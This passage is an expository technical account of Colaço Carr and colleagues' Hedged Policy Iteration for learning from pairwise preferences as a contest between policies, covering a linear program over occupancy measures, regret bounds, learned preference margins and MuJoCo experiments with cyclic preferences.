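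A discounted contest, studied in Colaço Carr's (2026) master's thesis at McGill University, avoids the problem. It uses the same criterion but replaces the long-run occupancy measures with discounted ones. These exist for every policy and every set of transition probabilities, so the contest needs no unichain condition. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that memoryless policies can reproduce the occupancy measures of policies with memory, including ensembles of policies and policies that change while in use.

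Multiplying the discounted measure by 1−γ makes its entries add up to 1, so they can be read as discounted shares. With γ = 0.99, a robot that leaves the lobby with a probability of about 2% per step, through either door equally often, has a share of 1/3 in each place. This stationary policy is optimal in the discounted contest, but the robot still leaves the lobby eventually, so its long-run share there is 0. The policy is optimal only for someone who really cares more about early steps.

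### A linear program of moderate size

If the transition probabilities and margins are known, a linear program can find an optimal policy exactly. The standard program for a two-player game would need a variable for each deterministic policy, which means 4¹⁰⁰ variables (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) for 100 states and 4 actions. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead describe policies by their occupancy measures, so their program needs only 501 variables and 901 constraints.

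For a fixed occupancy measure x, the rival faces an ordinary average-reward problem. When it is at the pair (s′, a′), the robot's expected margin over it is

m(s′, a′) = Σ x(s, a) · M((s, a), (s′, a′)),

and the rival wants the long-run average of m to be as low as possible. The program contains a number h(s) for each state, which works like a relative value in the rival's problem, and a number κ, the margin that the robot can guarantee. It maximises κ under these constraints:

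- for every pair (s′, a′), m(s′, a′) + Σ P(s″ | s′, a′) · h(s″) − h(s′) ≥ κ;
- every x(s, a) is at least 0, and together they add up to 1;
- for every state, the share of steps on which the robot arrives there equals the share on which it acts there.

Averaging the first constraint over the rival's occupancy measure shows why it works. The rival also arrives in each state as often as it acts there, so the terms with h cancel, and the robot's average margin over this rival is at least κ. By linear programming duality, some choice of h makes this bound exact for the strongest rival. The highest possible κ is 0, and the x that achieves it gives an optimal policy.

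The 501 variables are the 400 entries of x, the 100 values h(s) and κ. There are 400 constraints of the first kind, 401 of the second and 100 of the third. The program for an average-reward task has 400 variables and 501 constraints. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so solving a unichain contest exactly is in the complexity class P, as is solving a Markov decision process. Colaço Carr and colleagues call this surprising because contests are strictly more general than Markov decision processes.

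### Hedged Policy Iteration

A robot with cameras can't use a table of states, so Colaço Carr and colleagues propose an iterative algorithm, Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI). Its basic version still uses a table, but they can adapt it to neural networks.

HPI scores each state-action pair by comparing it with the current policy's own behaviour. Let

c(s, a) = Σ x(s′, a′) · M((s, a), (s′, a′)),

where x is the occupancy measure of the current policy π. If c(s, a) is positive, labelers prefer this pair on average to a random moment of the policy's run. The long-run average of c under π is 0, because a policy cannot beat itself.

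One can then treat c like a reward. The marginal value V(s) is the sum of all future values of c if the robot starts in s and follows π, and Q(s, a) is the same sum if it first takes action a. Unlike the relative values of an average-reward task, these sums need no average subtracted from each term. They satisfy

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).

The sums converge only if the contest is aperiodic as well as unichain. The delivery example meets this condition if each route occasionally takes one step longer.

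A version of the performance difference lemma connects these values to the average margin. For any rival π′ with occupancy measure x′,

M̄(π′, π) = Σ x′(s, a) · [Q(s, a) − V(s)].

The proof starts with the left side, which is the average of c over the rival's occupancy measure. By the recursion, c(s, a) is Q(s, a) minus the expected V of the next state. Over a long run of the rival, the average V of the next state equals the average V of the current state.

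HPI begins with a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability. Each iteration then has three steps.

1. It computes the policy's occupancy measure and adds it to a running average x̄.
2. It computes Q for the current policy.
3. In every state, it multiplies the probability of each action by e^(ηQ), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

In the delivery example, the first policy chooses each route with probability 1/3. Each step on the ramp has c = 1/6, and each step on the lift route or in the yard has c = −1/12. Adding up c over a round trip gives Q − V at the depot: −1/12 for the lift, 1/3 for the ramp and −1/4 for the yard. With η = 1, the new probabilities are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. The lemma also confirms the earlier result for a rival that always takes the ramp. This rival is at the depot on half its steps and has no choice on the others, so its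 lead is ½ × 1/3 = 1/6.

The policy keeps cycling as the update is repeated. As the robot uses the ramp more, the lift becomes more attractive, then the yard, then the ramp again. HPI therefore returns a policy whose occupancy measure is the average x̄, using the formula that converts an occupancy measure into action probabilities. For example, averaging the occupancy measures of always taking the lift and always using the yard gives a policy that spends half its time on each, so it chooses the lift three times as often. Averaging the action probabilities instead would make the robot choose the two routes equally often and spend three quarters of its time in the yard.

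HPI produces a single stationary policy, which suits a robot that never restarts. Swamy and colleagues' method instead draws one of its earlier policies before each episode.

### How many iterations HPI needs

The bound on HPI's optimality gap depends on how long the starting state affects the run. A robot that starts in a particular state will visit some states more often, and others less often, than if it had started at a random moment of a long run. The constant τ is an upper limit on the total size of these differences, for any policy and starting state. If M_max is the largest margin, V is at most M_max·τ in size and Q is at most twice that.

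The third step of HPI is the algorithm Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1995. Its regret bound applies in each state separately. With the right step size, no fixed choice of action probabilities in a state could have achieved an average lead over V of more than 4·M_max·τ·√(log A/K), where A is the number of actions and K the number of iterations. Now take any rival and weight the states by how often it visits them. By the lemma, the weighted sum is the rival's average margin over HPI's K policies. This equals its margin over the returned policy, because the margin is linear in the occupancy measure. Therefore

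optimality gap ≤ 4 · M_max · τ · √(log A / K).

With margins of at most 0.5, τ = 10 and 4 actions, a gap of 0.05 requires about 222,000 iterations. The prescribed step size is then 0.00025, so each update multiplies every probability by between 0.9975 and 1.0025 before rescaling.

The number of states does not appear in the formula, but it can affect τ, since a robot usually takes longer to get around a larger building. A τ of 10 is optimistic for such tasks. It is large enough if the robot returns to its starting distribution with probability 0.2 at every step. If that probability is only 0.001, the same calculation allows τ to be as large as 2,000, and the bound then requires about 9 billion iterations.

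Repeating the proof with a discount factor gives a similar bound for the discounted contest. Q is then at most M_max/(1−γ) in size, and the gap, measured with occupancies that add up to 1, is at most

(2 · M_max / (1−γ)) · √(log A / K).

This version does not involve τ and does not require the unichain or aperiodic condition. With γ = 0.99 and the other numbers unchanged, reaching a gap of 0.05 takes about 5.5 million iterations.

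### Learning the margins

Both the linear program and the bound for HPI assume exact knowledge of the transition probabilities and margins. Colaço Carr and colleagues give no bound on the number of steps or labeler answers needed to learn them.

In the task with 400 state-action pairs, a direct approach would estimate the margins of 79,800 different comparisons. Suppose the margins are win probabilities minus ½, and the learner solves the contest with estimates that are all within 0.05 of the true margins. No rival beats the resulting policy under the estimates, so none truly beats it by more than 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,000 answers per comparison, or 240 million in total, are enough to make every estimate this accurate with probability 95%.

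The linear program for a contest is hardly larger than the one for a reward, but a table of margins contains 200 times as many unknowns as a reward function, which would consist of only 400 numbers. In practice, the learner would have to assume that similar situations have similar margins, for instance by training a neural network to predict the labelers' answers.

### From tables to neural networks

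If a neural network represents the policy, the programmer can't directly set the action probabilities in each state. Colaço Carr and colleagues rewrite the update as a maximisation problem that rewards high Q-values and penalises large changes in the policy, and train the network on it. They prove that exact solutions preserve the bound.

HPI also does the final averaging through training. Minimising log loss on state-action pairs drawn from x̄ gives the policy with occupancy measure x̄, so HPI stores trajectories from all its iterations and trains a policy on them by behaviour cloning. To estimate c, it compares each recorded state-action pair with a sample of the others.

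A second version, HPI-Clip, limits how far the new action probabilities can move from the old ones. If the margins are differences in reward, it makes the same update as proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used 2017 algorithm that learns from observed rewards.

### Experiments with simulated robots

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested both versions on 13 control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with a default horizon of 2,048 steps. Eleven were standard tasks in which the margin was the difference in reward. The other two had cyclic preferences. In one, a walking robot is classed at each moment as high, fast or stable, whichever is most pronounced. High beats fast, fast beats stable and stable beats high, so the optimal policy spends a third of its time on each. In the other, a robot arm has to keep its fingertip far from the centre and ahead of its rival's in a counter-clockwise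 direction, and the optimal policy traces a circle.

The experiments compared HPI and HPI-Clip with Swamy and colleagues' self-play method. Each algorithm trained for a million steps, with ten random seeds per task. The measure was the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an algorithm learns faster or reaches better final performance. A result counts as better or worse in the table if the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

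| Tasks and margins | HPI against self-play: better / worse / unclear | HPI-Clip against self-play: better / worse / unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 11 reward tasks, true margins | 6 / 1 / 4 | 7 / 1 / 3 |
| 11 reward tasks, learned margins | 8 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 1 / 3 |
| 2 cyclic tasks, true margins | 2 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 0 |
| 2 cyclic tasks, learned margins | 2 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 0 |

In the cyclic tasks, they estimated the optimality gap by training another program to beat the learned policy. Apart from sampling error, this estimate can only be too low, because training may have missed a stronger rival, so they also checked the robots' behaviour. As the estimated gap fell, the arm drew a larger circle and the walker divided its time more evenly.

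For the learned margins, they saved 500 trajectories from each algorithm's earlier run, sampled 100,000 comparisons from them and trained three preference models, following Christiano and colleagues. They then restarted the algorithms with these models. But the earlier runs had used the true margins, so the models' training data already included good behaviour, and an algorithm that did well in its first run had better data for its second. With real labelers, a learner would have to find good behaviour while its preference model was still poor.

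The self-play method received coarser feedback than its competitors. Swamy and colleagues designed it for comparisons of whole trajectories, so in these experiments every step of an episode got the same score, the average over that episode. HPI and HPI-Clip received a separate score for each step. In the eleven reward tasks, this makes HPI-Clip practically the same as PPO with observed rewards, and the comparison mainly tests how much it helps to know which steps were good.

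Colaço Carr and colleagues tested this by varying the number of steps over which they averaged the scores. Averaging over one step gives HPI-Clip, and averaging over the whole episode gives self-play. In most tasks, performance fell as the number of steps increased. The advantage therefore seems to come largely from the finer feedback, which is available only if labelers can judge single moments.

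The experiments left out MTPO, the algorithm for whole conversations, and Wu and colleagues' methods, because both add a penalty to the goal. They also did not test the theorem's bound. The tasks had continuous actions, for which log A is infinite, and a million steps allowed only about 490 updates. Even with the four actions and other values used above, the bound after 490 updates is 1.06, more than the largest possible margin. The programs also estimated values with a discount factor of 0.99, and in the reward tasks they skipped the cloning step and returned the last policy, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

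In easy tasks such as balancing a pole, the performance of all three preference-based algorithms collapsed once their earlier policies were nearly optimal. The likely cause is the constant in the reward, which matters when episodes can end early. If every stored step earns the same reward, another step with the pole upright has a margin of 0, so the policy gains nothing by keeping it up longer. Colaço Carr and colleagues solved the problem by also comparing each step with 100 random steps from the first, untrained policy. In the reward tasks, each update then compares 2,048 new steps with up to 200 stored ones, or about 200 million comparisons over a million steps. A program can make that many comparisons, but people could label only a small sample, which would be used to train a preference model.
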